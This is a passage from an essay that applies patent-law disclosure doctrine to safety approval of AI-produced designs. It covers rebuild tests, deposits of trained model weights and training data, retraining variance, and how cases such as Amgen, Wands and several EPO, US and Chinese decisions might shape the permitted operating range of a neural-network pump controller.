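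The tolerance should reflect how much the developer's own copies vary. If ten brackets from the original workshop differ by 4% in stiffness, requiring agreement within 1% would fail good files, while allowing 20% might pass brackets with the wrong heat treatment. Testing more copies makes an unreliable file less likely to pass. A file that leads to a good part only half the time would pass a one-copy test half the time, but would produce three good parts in a row one time in eight and five in a row about 3% of the time.

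Suppose the reviewer of the pump bracket gives a team two weeks and five prints to reproduce it, with dimensions within 0.2 millimetres and stiffness within 5% of the original. The file gives the temperature for the heat treatment but doesn't say whether to cut the part off the printer's base plate before or after it. The team cuts the first two prints off before heat treatment, and they warp. It heat-treats the next three before cutting them off, and they match the original.

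This file would probably pass under *Wands*, which allows for some troubleshooting by a skilled reader. A deployment rule should be stricter and require the developer to add the missing sentence. Warping is easy to see, but if a factory guessed wrong about some other omitted detail, it might weaken the metal without changing its shape and not notice the mistake.

A pass shows that the file is complete enough for people like these to build the design. It doesn't show that the design is safe, because a good copy has the same weaknesses as the original. Patent law makes a similar distinction for drugs. The Federal Circuit held in *In re Brana* (1995) that a compound can be useful enough to patent long before anyone has shown that it is fit to give to patients. A pass also doesn't show that the team understands the design. A failure doesn't show that the design is bad, because an excellent bracket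 can come with a poor file.

For something as large as the turbine foundation, a team could instead rebuild the computer model and repeat the calculations from the file. That would test the description and the figures, but not the manufacturing instructions.

### Readers who use AI

The rebuilding team would probably want to use AI, and patent lawyers are already arguing about whether the skilled person may use it. Ni reports that in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), the Federal Circuit accepted that this person can apply machine learning beyond the exact uses described in earlier publications. That case concerned obviousness, the rule against patenting what a skilled person would readily have thought of. But the court has long recognised that better tools can make a field more predictable. In *In re Kubin* (2009), it reasoned that reliable laboratory techniques had made gene cloning more predictable.

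*Wands* itself supports the same conclusion, because it permits considerable experimentation if the work is "merely routine". An AI system that screens a million candidates overnight makes almost any search routine. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, makes this point through two friends on a sailboat, one of whom remarks that AI engines can "experiment endlessly". His main concern is that everything will then become obvious.

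Some commentators welcome the change. IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* describes a growing consensus that AI can help biotechnology companies satisfy the disclosure rules. It cites a 2025 article by Bargmann and Bohrer, who argue that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and how proteins bind to one another, can generate many variants of a known antibody and so remove the need for undue experimentation. AlphaFold 3 arrived about a year after *Amgen*, in which the Supreme Court quoted an expert who said that scientists could not yet translate an antibody's sequence into a known three-dimensional structure. Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025) expects patent owners to argue that they need fewer examples because readers can predict the rest. JD Supra's *Artificial Ingenuity* goes further and suggests that generative AI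 could itself serve as the modern skilled person.

Others object that a reader equipped with AI is no longer ordinary. Ni cites July 2024 comments to the Patent Office in which Amgen argued that a person with AI has extraordinary skill, and the drug industry's trade association called AI drug discovery recent and highly experimental. These objections weaken as the tools spread, but limited access to proprietary models is likely to remain a problem for longer. Venable also warns that if a patent relies on such a model, challengers can say that only people with similar systems could reproduce the invention. Ni adds that drug companies usually keep their models and training data confidential, and that the same model can give different answers to identical instructions.

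It is also unclear whether extremely fast AI screening would enable a claim or would still be trial and error, a question IPWatchdog raises. *Baxalta* suggests it would still be trial and error, at least where the patent offers no guidance beyond "make candidates and test them". The court objected to the random search itself, and speed does not make a search less random. A patent owner would have a much better argument if they could prove that their model reliably predicts which candidates will work.

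Patent law gives applicants some reason not to exaggerate what a skilled reader can do, which a deployment rule would not. As Burk and Lemley explain, a more skilled reader needs less disclosure but also finds more inventions obvious. A reader of the IPWatchdog article argued that if an idea plus an AI engine is enough to enable an invention, it is also enough to make it obvious, so applicants should be careful what they ask for. This check is imperfect. *AI innovation and a ‘person skilled in the art’* (2025), a journal editorial, describes a skilled person who is a "donkey" when judging inventiveness and a "genius" when judging disclosure. But a developer seeking approval for a bracket doesn't care whether the bracket is obvious, and would always prefer to assume the most capable reader available.

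If a workshop has capable enough AI, the bracket's file could contain only the bolt positions, the pump's weight and an instruction to design something suitable. The workshop might well produce a good bracket from that, perhaps even the same one, but the human reviewer would know less about it than she would from a conventional drawing. So if the file is meant to let people check the design, the test should not be whether they can rebuild it with AI's help.

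The rebuild team should be allowed to use any generally available AI tool, because real workshops use AI and skilled persons have always had the tools of their trade. A team without AI might fail for reasons that no actual manufacturer would encounter. But the team should have to record everything the tool supplied that the file did not, and the developer should have to add those details to the file before approval. For instance, if the AI worked out the order of cutting and heat treatment, the developer would add that order to the file.

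This also protects people who use the file later. The pump may run for thirty years, and the AI system that filled the gaps in its documentation could be withdrawn long before a maintenance engineer needs to print a replacement bracket.

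## Designs that contain a trained model: data, weights and deposits

The pump controller is harder to describe than the bracket because it contains a neural network. Suppose the network reads six sensors and sets the pump's speed. Engineers choose the network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, but a training program sets the weights, which are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The program runs the network on recorded examples, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, often millions of times. Nobody wrote the rule that the controller follows, and an engineer who reads the weights will not recognise a rule in them.

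A design file for this controller could contain the architecture, the training data, the training program, the weights, or all four. Patent offices and their appeal boards have differed on which of these a specification needs.

### Rules that nobody understands and rules that nobody can write down

In *Describing Black-Box Medicine* (2015), the law professor Nicholson Price considered whether inventors could patent opaque algorithms that help doctors choose treatments. He distinguished two kinds of opacity.

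A practically opaque rule is one that people can write down but can't understand. Price imagines an algorithm which finds that patients respond well to a treatment if thirty of their characteristics fall within thirty interconnected ranges. A doctor could apply this rule with a checklist, but it is almost certainly too complex for scientists to explain biologically or test in a clinical trial. A formally opaque rule is one that nobody can write down. Price compares it to the skill of a radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays and reliably spots tumours, but can't say how she does it. He puts deep neural networks in this group.

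Price thought practically opaque rules could meet the disclosure requirements. The formula itself describes the invention, and a skilled reader can use the invention by applying the formula. Price cites a 1911 Supreme Court decision for the rule that an inventor need not know why an invention works. But a patent can't claim more than its disclosure teaches. An inventor who doesn't know why the thirty ranges matter can't say which of them could be wider, so the patent would probably cover little beyond the exact formula.

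Price saw no way to write an adequate specification for formally opaque rules, and suggested two workarounds from biotechnology. The inventor could deposit a copy of the whole algorithm in a public repository, or could disclose the training process and the dataset and claim whatever algorithm results. The second option, called a product-by-process claim, is hard to enforce because it doesn't cover a competitor who reaches the same result by other means. Price expected patents on both kinds of rule to be narrow, and suggested that black-box medicine might need more direct incentives than patents.

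His second category is too strong if taken literally. A trained network is a formula with many numbers in it. If the pump controller's network has six inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output, training sets 1,313 numbers, which would fit on a few printed pages. A workshop that typed them in correctly, with the right architecture, would have the same network. Large models have billions of weights, which nobody would print, but they still fit in a file. People can't, however, write down a shorter rule that describes what the network is doing.

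A file of weights therefore turns Price's second kind of opacity into his first when the aim is to describe and rebuild a model. The two kinds never differed much when the aim is to understand it. Price says that the distinction matters little to science or medicine and becomes important only in patent law.

### Three European decisions

The EPO Boards of Appeal's decision *T 0161/18* (2020) concerned an Austrian research company's application to patent a method of using a blood-pressure curve measured away from the heart to work out how much blood the heart pumps. A neural network converted the curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the body's main artery. The application suggested a type of network and a standard training method, according to Maucher Jenkins' *The misunderstood classic*. Its only guidance on the training data was that they should cover patients of different ages,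 sexes, body types and states of health. The board held that a skilled reader could not repeat the training, because the application didn't specify which data were suitable or provide even one suitable dataset.

The gap also weakened the company's argument that its network made the measurement more precise. The board gave it no credit for this because nothing in the text showed that anyone had adapted the network to the task. A 2001 conference paper had already described a network for the same conversion, and the board found the method obvious as well. The same reader could readily think of using a network and yet be unable to train it, because having an idea takes less information than carrying it out.

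In *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, Hagel called the decision a milestone. He knew of no earlier case in which an EPO board had refused an AI application for not disclosing training data, and the board had raised the objection itself. The decision is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because the applicant never replied to the objection and asked for a decision on the written record.

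The second case, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024), concerned wear in the heat-resistant lining of vessels that hold molten metal. The patent described collecting data on the lining, the melt and the production process, and building a model to calculate the wear. It did not specify the network's structure, how its units process their inputs, or how to train it. The owner replied that a machine-learning model learns on its own which inputs matter and which to ignore.

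The board answered that training may well filter out irrelevant inputs but can't make up for an important one that is missing. The owner also proposed using data from a steelworks' normal operation. But steelworks try to keep their processes as constant as possible, so those data would vary little, and the model might learn accidental correlations. The pump controller could have the same problem, because it needs to work when bearings are failing, and records from a well-run plant contain few such cases.

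The most recent case, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* (2025), involved a device for waste incineration plants. A camera photographs the rubbish in the storage pit, and a machine-learning model estimates its composition, which helps the plant control its crane and furnace. The claim covered any "data of" an image as input and any "value representing composition" as output. The EPO's opposition division had let the patent stand, but the board revoked it in November 2025.

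The board found no concrete example in the patent that paired a particular kind of image data with a particular output. The patent also gave no details of a model or its training, and no information about accuracy. A reader would have had to choose an input, an output and a type of model, train and test the model, then start again with another combination. The board called this a comprehensive research programme. It objected to the lack of guidance on where to start, not simply to the breadth of the claim or the work that each trial takes.

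About five weeks before the decision, the patent owner submitted a detailed example with sample images, statistics on the training data, the learning algorithm and the measured accuracy. The board accepted that this was one way to make the invention work. But the patent didn't contain those details, and they weren't all common knowledge. The example also sorted waste into only three classes, while the claim extended to a flammability index with steps of 1%, and the board couldn't see how a reader would get from three classes to such an index.

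A safety reviewer would have welcomed that document, even if it came late. She would be approving only one system for one plant, not every method of assessing waste from a photograph.

### No ready-made European standard

Lawyers had begun to draw lessons from these cases about how much an application must disclose. Bardehle's *Training of an artificial neural network* found "very relevant clues" in the blood-pressure decision. In the waste-pit case, the opponent went further and argued that the two earlier decisions set criteria that every machine-learning patent must meet.

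The board refused to read them that way. It said there are "no special requirements and no general rules" for judging whether a patent discloses a model and its training sufficiently. In its view, the blood-pressure decision didn't explain in enough detail what was missing, and the furnace decision only illustrated how far that patent's claims exceeded its content. It added that its own reasoning didn't set universal criteria either.

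It also explained that a checklist would be a mistake in patent law because detail about one part of an invention can make up for missing detail about another. For example, a skilled reader may be able to work out what kind of model is needed from clearly defined inputs and outputs, or infer what the input data must be like from a clearly defined intended use.

So European patent law has no standard for trained models that rule-makers could copy. They can take the general question of whether a skilled reader could carry out everything the developer claims without a research project from the waste-pit decision, but they have to write their own list of what developers must disclose.

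I would not apply the board's reason against a fixed list to a safety file, though.

A patent may leave gaps that a skilled reader can fill, and readers who fill them differently still have the invention, but workshops that fill the gaps in the controller's file differently end up with different controllers. The developer also has every item already, so providing the complete list takes little work.

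### American appeals and Chinese examples

The US Patent Office's appeal board has been more willing to let readers supply the model. In *Ex parte Kirti*, the case about sorting users into groups, the examiner objected that the specification did not disclose the machine-learning algorithm. The board replied that a skilled reader could choose any appropriate type of model, such as a neural network or a linear regression, because the methods for training them are well known.

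The applicants in *Ex parte Allen* (2021) lost. Sterne Kessler explains that their system read patients' medical records, listed their medications and used a scoring rubric to decide which to remove. The applicants didn't explain in the specification how the system produced or compared the scores. They wrote that an expert might set the weights, or that the weights "may be learned through a machine learning process, or the like". The board held that this described a desired result but not how to achieve it. According to Sterne Kessler, the outcomes differed because Kirti relied on conventional techniques, whereas the scoring was the new part of Allen's invention.

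Both of those appeals were about written description. *Ex parte Lev* (2024) was about enablement, and it suggests that explanation is too simple. The applicants claimed a way of detecting anomalies in data with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The technique was well known, and a Google Scholar search for it returned over 10,000 results. The applicants argued that they only needed to disclose their new way of manipulating the data and could treat the network as a black box. The board accepted that the field was mature and its practitioners highly skilled, but it rejected the argument because the specification described the task as "extremely complex" and contained no working example.

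The examiner in *Lev* had listed 18 missing elements. They included:

- the loss functions, which measure the error that training tries to reduce
- pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language
- the parameters, weights and coefficients
- the layout of the architecture
- the unlabelled data
- an analysis of convergence and stability, meaning whether training settles on a steady result

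Sterne Kessler thinks the list works as a checklist of what examiners may expect. It is the closest these cases come to listing what a design file should contain, and it is a good starting point. But an examiner wrote it for one application, and the application in *Kirti* passed with far less.

Disclosure rules may soon matter more in American AI patent cases. Law360's *Broader eligibility for AI related patents may be coming* reports that in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a Patent Office panel called the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure the "traditional and appropriate tools" for limiting patents. The office designated the decision precedential in November 2025, according to the USPTO's *Precedential informative decisions*. If examiners reject fewer AI claims as abstract ideas, they will probably rely more on these rules.

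China has had a general disclosure rule for AI inventions since January 1, 2026 (translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination*). If an invention involves building or training an AI model, the specification should generally describe the model's necessary modules, levels or connections, and the specific steps and parameters of the training. If the invention applies a model to a particular field, the specification should explain how the inputs and outputs relate to each other. The rule doesn't mention the trained weights or the dataset.

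Two examples in the guidelines show how examiners should apply it. One application describes a network that extracts features from photographs of faces. The network includes a module that locates the relevant regions of the face, but the application doesn't say where in the network the module sits. The omission is acceptable under the guidelines because the module works in any position and skilled readers know how to build both the network and the module.

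The guidelines reject the other application, which predicts cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the patient's face. Blood tests include dozens of indicators, and the application doesn't specify which ones matter. The link between faces and most cancers is uncertain, and the applicant gives no data showing that the method works better than existing tumour markers, or even better than chance.

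| Case or example | Task of the model | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T 0161/18 (EPO, 2020) | Convert a blood-pressure curve | No suitable training data | Refused |
| T 1669/21 (EPO, 2024) | Calculate wear in a furnace lining | No specific inputs, model or training method | Revoked |
| T 0048/24 (EPO, 2025) | Judge waste from images | No concrete example, and no guidance across a broad claim | Revoked |
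| *Kirti* (US, 2021) | Sort users into groups | Training inputs, outputs and method disclosed; model conventional | Accepted |
| *Allen* (US, 2021) | Score a patient's medications | No account of how the scoring works | Rejected |
| *Lev* (US, 2024) | Detect anomalies | 18 missing elements and no working example | Rejected |
| Face features (China, 2026) | Extract features from photographs | Structure clear, position of one module left open | Accepted |
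| Cancer prediction (China, 2026) | Estimate cancer risk | Key indicators and validation data missing | Rejected |

A reviewer could not identify the exact model from even the two disclosures that passed. Readers of Kirti may choose between a neural network and a linear regression, and readers of the Chinese example may put a module wherever they like. That freedom is reasonable when a patent protects a method, but a reviewer who approves one controller has to know which one it is.

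### What developers disclose in practice

Granted patents often disclose less than these decisions would suggest. Aboy, Price and colleagues (2024), in *The sufficiency of disclosure of medical artificial intelligence patents*, found substantial gaps in what the patents disclose and called for better guidelines for examiners. *The Patent Landscape of AI-Based Imaging Diagnostics for Osteoporosis*, a review of patents filed between June 2022 and June 2025, reports that many describe a conceptual pipeline without detailed validation data, and that the systems are hard to reproduce or compare because the patents lack full implementation details.

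Scientific papers are a useful comparison because their authors have less reason to withhold information. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that 107 of 268 studies in leading journals (39.9%) shared their models. The rate was 73.3% for traditional regression models but only 11.5% for deep-learning models. The likely reason, which is close to Price's distinction, is that authors can print a regression as a formula or a short list of coefficients.

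One of the journals, *Radiology*, required authors to share their code. Of its 21 deep-learning studies, 14 did so, but only two shared the trained model. The sample is small, but it suggests that a disclosure rule should explicitly require the weights, because developers who have to share code will often not share the weights as well.

### Depositing the model

Price's first workaround adapts the deposits that patent law allows for living cells. The inventor sends a sample to a recognised depositary and refers to the deposit in the patent, and other people can then obtain samples. Price cites *Enzo Biochem v. Gen-Probe* (2002), in which the Federal Circuit held that a reference to a deposit can satisfy the written description requirement. According to the Patent Office's manual, access to the material may be necessary when words alone aren't enough for readers to make and use the invention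 reproducibly.

A trained model is in some ways easier to deposit than a cell line, because cells can mutate or die, while a file of weights can be copied exactly. A digital fingerprint of the file lets a reviewer confirm that the pump's controller runs the version she approved.

Weights can't run on their own, so the deposit also needs the architecture, the software that runs the network, and the code that prepares the sensor readings. If the developer trained the network on temperatures in Celsius and the factory connects a sensor that reports Fahrenheit, the controller sets the wrong speed even though its weights are correct.

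With a complete deposit, the reviewer can run the controller on any readings, including ones that would be dangerous to create on a real pump. Trying ten values for each of the six sensors gives a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can run in a few seconds. She can also repeat the same tests after every update to see what changed.

She could also learn from the training data which conditions it covered. Suppose the developer used 40,000 hours of records, and the coolant was above 60°C for only three of those hours. The network will still produce a speed at 70°C, with no indication that it is extrapolating. She could check too whether the developer's test examples had appeared in the training data, which would make the controller look more accurate than it is.

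*The sufficiency of disclosure of AI inventions* (Aboy, Lath and colleagues, 2024) calls training data an integral part of an AI system's definition, because training turns a generic model into one that solves a particular problem. In 2018 the world's five largest patent offices said that applicants can meet the disclosure requirement by, for example, explaining how they trained the model and providing the data.

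Hagel considers public access to training data impractical, and undesirable for applicants who want to keep the data confidential. He proposes that applicants instead describe how they selected and processed the data, so that a skilled reader could assemble a suitable dataset. He compares this to software patents, where it became sufficient to describe the program's structure and sequence of operations without disclosing the source code.

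This would be a fair compromise for a patent, but a description of the selection method won't reveal that only three hours of records were above 60°C. A safety reviewer can see the data in confidence, so most of Hagel's objection no longer applies. Medical records are harder to share, because privacy law may prevent them from leaving the hospital. The reviewer might then have to run her checks on the hospital's computers.

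A deposit also captures the model at only one moment. Price foresaw medical models that change as new data arrive, which makes them harder to validate. A pump controller that keeps learning after installation would soon differ from its deposit. The simplest rule would require the developer to freeze the weights and submit each update as a new version.

### Why retraining may give a different model

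Depositing the weights is useful even if the file includes the data and the training program. A reviewer could use these to train the network herself, but as Sterne Kessler notes, running the same code on the same data twice can yield models that perform differently. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The order in which a processor adds numbers can also change the rounding slightly, and small differences can grow over millions of steps. Developers can often get identical results by fixing the random choices and using the same hardware and software, but this may stop working after an upgrade.

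Two networks trained by the same procedure may perform equally well on ordinary data and still respond differently in rare cases. Suppose the developer's controller and the reviewer's retrained copy both hold the pump's pressure within 2% of the target. If a temperature sensor then fails and reads zero, one network might slow the pump down while the other runs it at full speed. The training data included no failed sensors, so nothing in training made the two networks respond the same way.

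Price thought it unclear whether depositing the components of such an algorithm would satisfy patent law's written description requirement if the same process could give a slightly different outcome each time. The answer seems easier for a safety rule, because the same data and code could produce a range of controllers, and only the weights identify the one that will run the pump.

Retraining is still worth doing, because it tests whether the recipe is reliable. A reviewer could compare the retrained networks with the normal variation between the developer's own networks, just as the rebuild test for the bracket compared copies with the normal variation between the developer's own parts. She would also need to know how many networks the developer trained. If the developer trained 50 and deposited the best, the file should record this and include the results of the other 49. Otherwise the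 reviewer will face the same problem the Patent Office had with Wands's frozen cell lines.

Retraining a network a few times is an unreliable way to find rare faults. If one retrained network in ten mishandles the failed sensor, five retrainings will produce no faulty network about 59% of the time. Testing the deposited network on that failure is quick, but someone has to think of the test.

### Having the model without understanding it

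A laboratory can grow a deposited cell line and use its antibodies for years without knowing why they bind so well. That is enough for patent law, because the deposit is meant to let other people use the invention. Similarly, a reviewer with a deposited controller can run, copy and measure it but may have no idea why it slows the pump when two particular readings rise together.

For a small controller, testing can partly replace understanding, as with the million combinations above. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as systems grow. With twenty sensors instead of six, ten values for each would give 10^20 combinations, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about three million years. Many controllers also respond to earlier readings, which multiplies the possibilities again. The reviewer therefore has to choose which cases to test, and to choose well she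 needs some idea of how the controller works.

The people who maintain the pump will have the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer wants to replace an old pressure sensor with one that responds twice as fast. With a conventional controller, he could look up how the program uses the pressure reading and work out what the change would do. Here he would have to retest the controller with the new sensor, even though he has all 1,313 numbers and all the training data.

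## Setting the range of uses the file supports

Once the reviewer has tested the pump controller, she has to decide what uses to approve it for. The developer will probably want broad wording, such as "all cooling pumps", even if the tests covered one pump in one plant. Patent applicants also have an incentive to claim broadly. American courts have been deciding since at least the 1840s how much an inventor has to teach in exchange for a broad claim, and an approval rule could borrow much from their answers.

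### Twenty-six antibodies and a claim to all the others

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned drugs that lower cholesterol. A protein called PCSK9 destroys the receptors that remove LDL, or "bad", cholesterol from the blood. An antibody can prevent this by attaching to a "sweet spot" on PCSK9, a stretch of 15 of its 692 amino acids. Amgen and Sanofi each developed such an antibody, and in 2011 each got a patent that identified its own antibody by its amino acid sequence. Nobody challenged those patents. But in 2014 Amgen got two more patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to particular amino acids in the sweet spot and blocks PCSK9 from reaching the receptors. Amgen then sued Sanofi.

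Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 antibodies that bind to the sweet spot on PCSK9 and block it, along with the three-dimensional structures of two of them. It offered two methods for finding the rest. In the "roadmap", scientists make a range of antibodies, then test which ones bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the sweet spot, and which of those block PCSK9. In "conservative substitution", they take an antibody that works, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the result still works.

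The Court unanimously held the disputed claims invalid for lack of enablement. It accepted that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies, but the claims covered at least millions of other candidates. The Court called the two methods "little more than two research assignments". Scientists couldn't always predict what changing a single amino acid would do, so anyone who followed either method had to make antibodies and see which ones worked, as Amgen had done.

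The Court borrowed a comparison from a group of law professors. An inventor has a combination lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, which gives about 10^130 possible settings. He finds 26 combinations that open it, then claims every combination that works and tells other people to try settings at random. His advice would eventually produce more working combinations, but he hasn't taught anyone how to find them. According to SCOTUSblog, a patent on the 26 antibodies alone would presumably have been valid, and the trouble with the roadmap was that it would also produce millions of antibodies that don't work.

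Amgen complained that the Federal Circuit had counted the time it would take to make every antibody in the class. The justices agreed that this would be the wrong test, though they doubted that the lower court had used it. The same reasoning applies to design files, because no developer can test a controller in every condition it will meet. A file can support a wide range of conditions without covering each one, if readers can tell in advance which ones the controller will work in.

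### The telegraph, the lamp and the bricks

The Court relied on much older cases. In 1854 it had upheld the seven claims in Samuel Morse's telegraph patent that were limited to the equipment he designed. It rejected the eighth, which claimed any use of electric current, "however developed", to print signs at a distance. The Court observed that if this claim were valid, Morse could have announced that electromagnetism prints at a distance without describing his machine.

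William Sawyer and Albon Man made an electric lamp with a conductor of carbonized paper. It worked badly and soon fell out of use, but their patent claimed conductors made from any carbonized fibrous or textile material. Thomas Edison sent men around the world to collect bamboo, found a Japanese variety whose fibres run nearly parallel, and used it to make a much better lamp. Sawyer and Man sued because bamboo is fibrous and their patent therefore covered it. They lost in 1895, because most fibrous and textile materials didn't work and their patent gave no way to tell which ones would.

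But the Court said the broad claim might have been valid if Sawyer and Man had disclosed "a quality common" to these materials that made them suitable for lamps. In *Amgen* it said again that one or a few examples may be enough if the inventor also identifies a general quality that the whole class shares and that makes its members fit for the purpose.

Two other cases cited in *Amgen* suggest that this quality matters more than the size of the class. In 1928 the Court rejected a claim to treating rubber with any of a group of only 50 to 100 substances, because the inventor had not disclosed a shared feature that made them all effective. In 1846 it had upheld a patent on making bricks from clay mixed with coal dust. Clays vary widely, but the inventor gave a general rule for the proportions and two alternatives for unusual clays, and brickmakers could adjust the mixture themselves.

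### A benefit that every mouse would share

The UK Supreme Court (2020) addressed a different gap in *Regeneron v. Kymab*. Regeneron had patented mice with human antibody genes inserted next to their own, so that they produced part-human, part-mouse antibodies. Mathys & Squire (2020), a firm of patent attorneys, explain that readers could use the patents to make mice with up to 5% of the relevant human genes, though the claims covered mice with any amount. Nobody invented the techniques for inserting the full set until 2011.

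The Court of Appeal had upheld the patents. According to the law firm CMS's *Supreme Court Decision*, it reasoned that all the mice would benefit from the same genetic arrangement, and that this "principle of general application" justified a broad monopoly even if some of the mice couldn't yet be made. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one. According to Bird & Bird's *Patents*, the majority held that it isn't enough that every product in the range would deliver the same benefit if somebody could make it, however valuable the invention. IPWatchdog's *UK Supreme Court Refuses to ‘Water Down’ Sufficiency Requirement* (2020) reports that the majority refused to "water down" the requirement because doing so would favour patentees at the public's expense.

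So a general quality has to help readers make the things in the class, and a promise that they would all be good isn't enough. A safety reviewer also has to worry that some things readers can make won't work. A workshop with a metal printer can make the pump bracket in any size the design program generates, but that doesn't show that every size will hold a pump.

### Whether this is unfair to pioneers

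In *The Death of the Genus Claim* (2021), Karshtedt, Lemley and Seymore criticised the Federal Circuit for moving in this direction, calling the courts' stricter approach "bad law and bad policy". The Supreme Court endorsed the result two years later in *Amgen*. A genus claim covers a group of related chemicals instead of a single one, and the article describes such claims as the central feature of patent law in chemistry, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. A competitor can often change one atom or amino acid without losing the effect, so a patent confined to the tested examples may protect very little.

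The Hudson Institute makes a similar argument from the Wright brothers' patent, but the Wrights' success doesn't show that Amgen should have won. Judge Learned Hand held that the patent covered a rival's aeroplane with a modified control arrangement, and an appeals court later called the brothers "pioneers in the practical art of flying" whose claims deserved a liberal reading. But Hand also found the modification obvious and within reach of any skilled operator. A skilled reader of Amgen's patents couldn't have worked out the next antibody that way.

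Amgen warned that losing the case would destroy the incentive to make breakthroughs, and the justices left that judgement to Congress. The best evidence against the warning comes from the critics Karshtedt and colleagues, who found that invention, investment and patenting had continued much as before, even though they thought many of the patents involved were no longer valid. They wrote before the Supreme Court's decision, so companies may have changed their behaviour since.

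This objection is much weaker for an approval rule. A competitor gains nothing when a reviewer approves a bracket for one pump and not for others, and the developer can submit more tests later. Narrow approvals mainly hurt those who would have benefited from the untested uses, such as a hospital that wants to use the same pump in a hotter room.

### From claims to operating ranges

A rule based on *Amgen* would limit a design's approval to what the evidence and teaching in its file support. A developer might seek approval for a family of designs, such as every bracket the program could generate for pumps under 20 kilograms. This is close to Amgen's claim, and the file would have to explain how to tell which brackets would work. More often, the developer will want approval for one design across a range of conditions.

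Suppose she has tested the bracket with a 20-kilogram pump whose motor turns 50 times a second, and asks for approval for all pumps up to that weight with the same motor speed. A lighter pump puts less load on the struts, but it also raises the natural frequency at which the bracket and pump vibrate together. If this frequency is 35 cycles a second with the 20-kilogram pump, halving the pump's weight raises it by a factor of √2, to about 49.5 (ignoring the weight of the bracket). This is so close to the motor's speed that the vibrations could build up until the bracket breaks.

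The test result therefore doesn't support approving every pump up to 20 kilograms, but an engineer who knows the formula can still extend the result to part of that range. Pumps between 16 and 20 kilograms have natural frequencies below 40, which might be far enough from the motor's speed. The formula is like the common quality that Sawyer and Man failed to disclose, because the reviewer can use it to decide which untested weights to approve and which to exclude.

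Often nobody has such a formula for an AI-produced design, although an explanation of why the design works can sometimes provide one. Without a formula, a broad request has the same weakness as the claim in the waste-pit case (T 0048/24), which covered far more than the patent disclosed.

### What 26 successes prove

The developer of the neural-network controller has no formula either, so she relies on trials. Suppose she draws 26 operating conditions at random from the range she wants approved, and the controller works in all of them. If it fails in a fraction *p* of the range, the probability of 26 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^26, which drops to 5% when *p* is 0.109. She can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 11%, because a controller with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such experiments.

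An 11% failure rate would be far too high for a cooling pump. The developer would need 299 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

Hand-picked examples don't support even the 11% figure. Amgen's 26 antibodies were on its list because they worked. If only one candidate in a thousand had worked, a laboratory could have screened about 26,000 and published the same list. Judge Newman had a similar concern in *Wands*, where the inventors chose which nine cell lines to analyse. A developer who wants credit for 26 successes should have to choose the conditions at random before running the trials, and report all the results.

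The calculation also applies only to the range of conditions she drew from. If all 26 trials took place in July, they don't establish a limit on the failure rate in January.

Even a good random sample can easily miss a rare danger. If the controller mishandles a kind of sensor fault that makes up 0.5% of the range, 26 random trials will miss it about 88% of the time and 299 trials about 22% of the time. The reviewer should also search deliberately for dangerous conditions. Her file should keep those results separate from the random trials, because cases chosen to be difficult will make the controller look less reliable than it is in ordinary use.

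### Technology that arrives later

Both patents and approvals can raise questions about technology that didn't exist when they were written. The Federal Circuit decided such a case, *In re Entresto*, in January 2025. Entresto is a heart drug that had more than $3 billion in US sales in 2023. Novartis had a 2002 patent on two drugs, valsartan and sacubitril, "administered in combination". The only known way to combine them then was as a physical mixture. Four years later, scientists discovered that weak chemical bonds could hold the two together in a single "complex". Entresto is sold in that form, and a generic manufacturer, MSN, wanted to sell a copy.

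MSN argued that the patent covered only separate components. The trial judge disagreed, partly because Novartis had told the Patent Office that the patent covered Entresto in order to extend its term. MSN then conceded infringement and challenged the patent's validity instead. The judge held that Novartis didn't have to enable a complex that nobody knew about in 2002. But the judge also held that Novartis couldn't have possessed such a complex, for the same reason, so the patent failed the written description test.

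The Federal Circuit reversed the second ruling. It said that the complex "is not what is claimed" and that later improvements can't "reach back" and invalidate the patent on the original invention. It left the finding of infringement in place.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, MSN's lawyers Vora, Pearl and Brellis (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They complained that Novartis had won by reading "combination" broadly for infringement and narrowly for validity. They also pointed out that in 2019 the Federal Circuit had invalidated a patent on a hepatitis C treatment because it covered a compound that nobody had made until about a year after filing. They treated Edison's bamboo as the original example of later technology defeating an earlier claim. The comparison is imperfect, since bamboo was not new when Sawyer and Man applied for their patent. The Supreme Court declined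 to hear the case in December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *MSN Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2025).

Masur and Ouellette, in *Patent Disclosure and After-Arising Technologies*, found the court's reasoning peculiar because they could not see how a complex that infringes the claim could be unclaimed. They would apply the rule from their mithril example, under which the patent stays valid but covers a later technology only if a skilled person who has that technology could combine it with the patent's teaching without undue experimentation. Under that rule, the court in *Entresto* would have asked whether making the complex was a simple application of a known method or took extensive research. Novartis later patented the complex as a nonobvious discovery, which suggests it took research, but the courts never looked into this.

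A reader of the post objected that once a skilled person has the new technology, little difficulty remains. If somebody patents a pencil and somebody else later adds an eraser, the pencil is still the patented one. The objection is fair for an eraser, which leaves the pencil unchanged, but less convincing for two drugs that have to crystallise together.

### Changing an approved design

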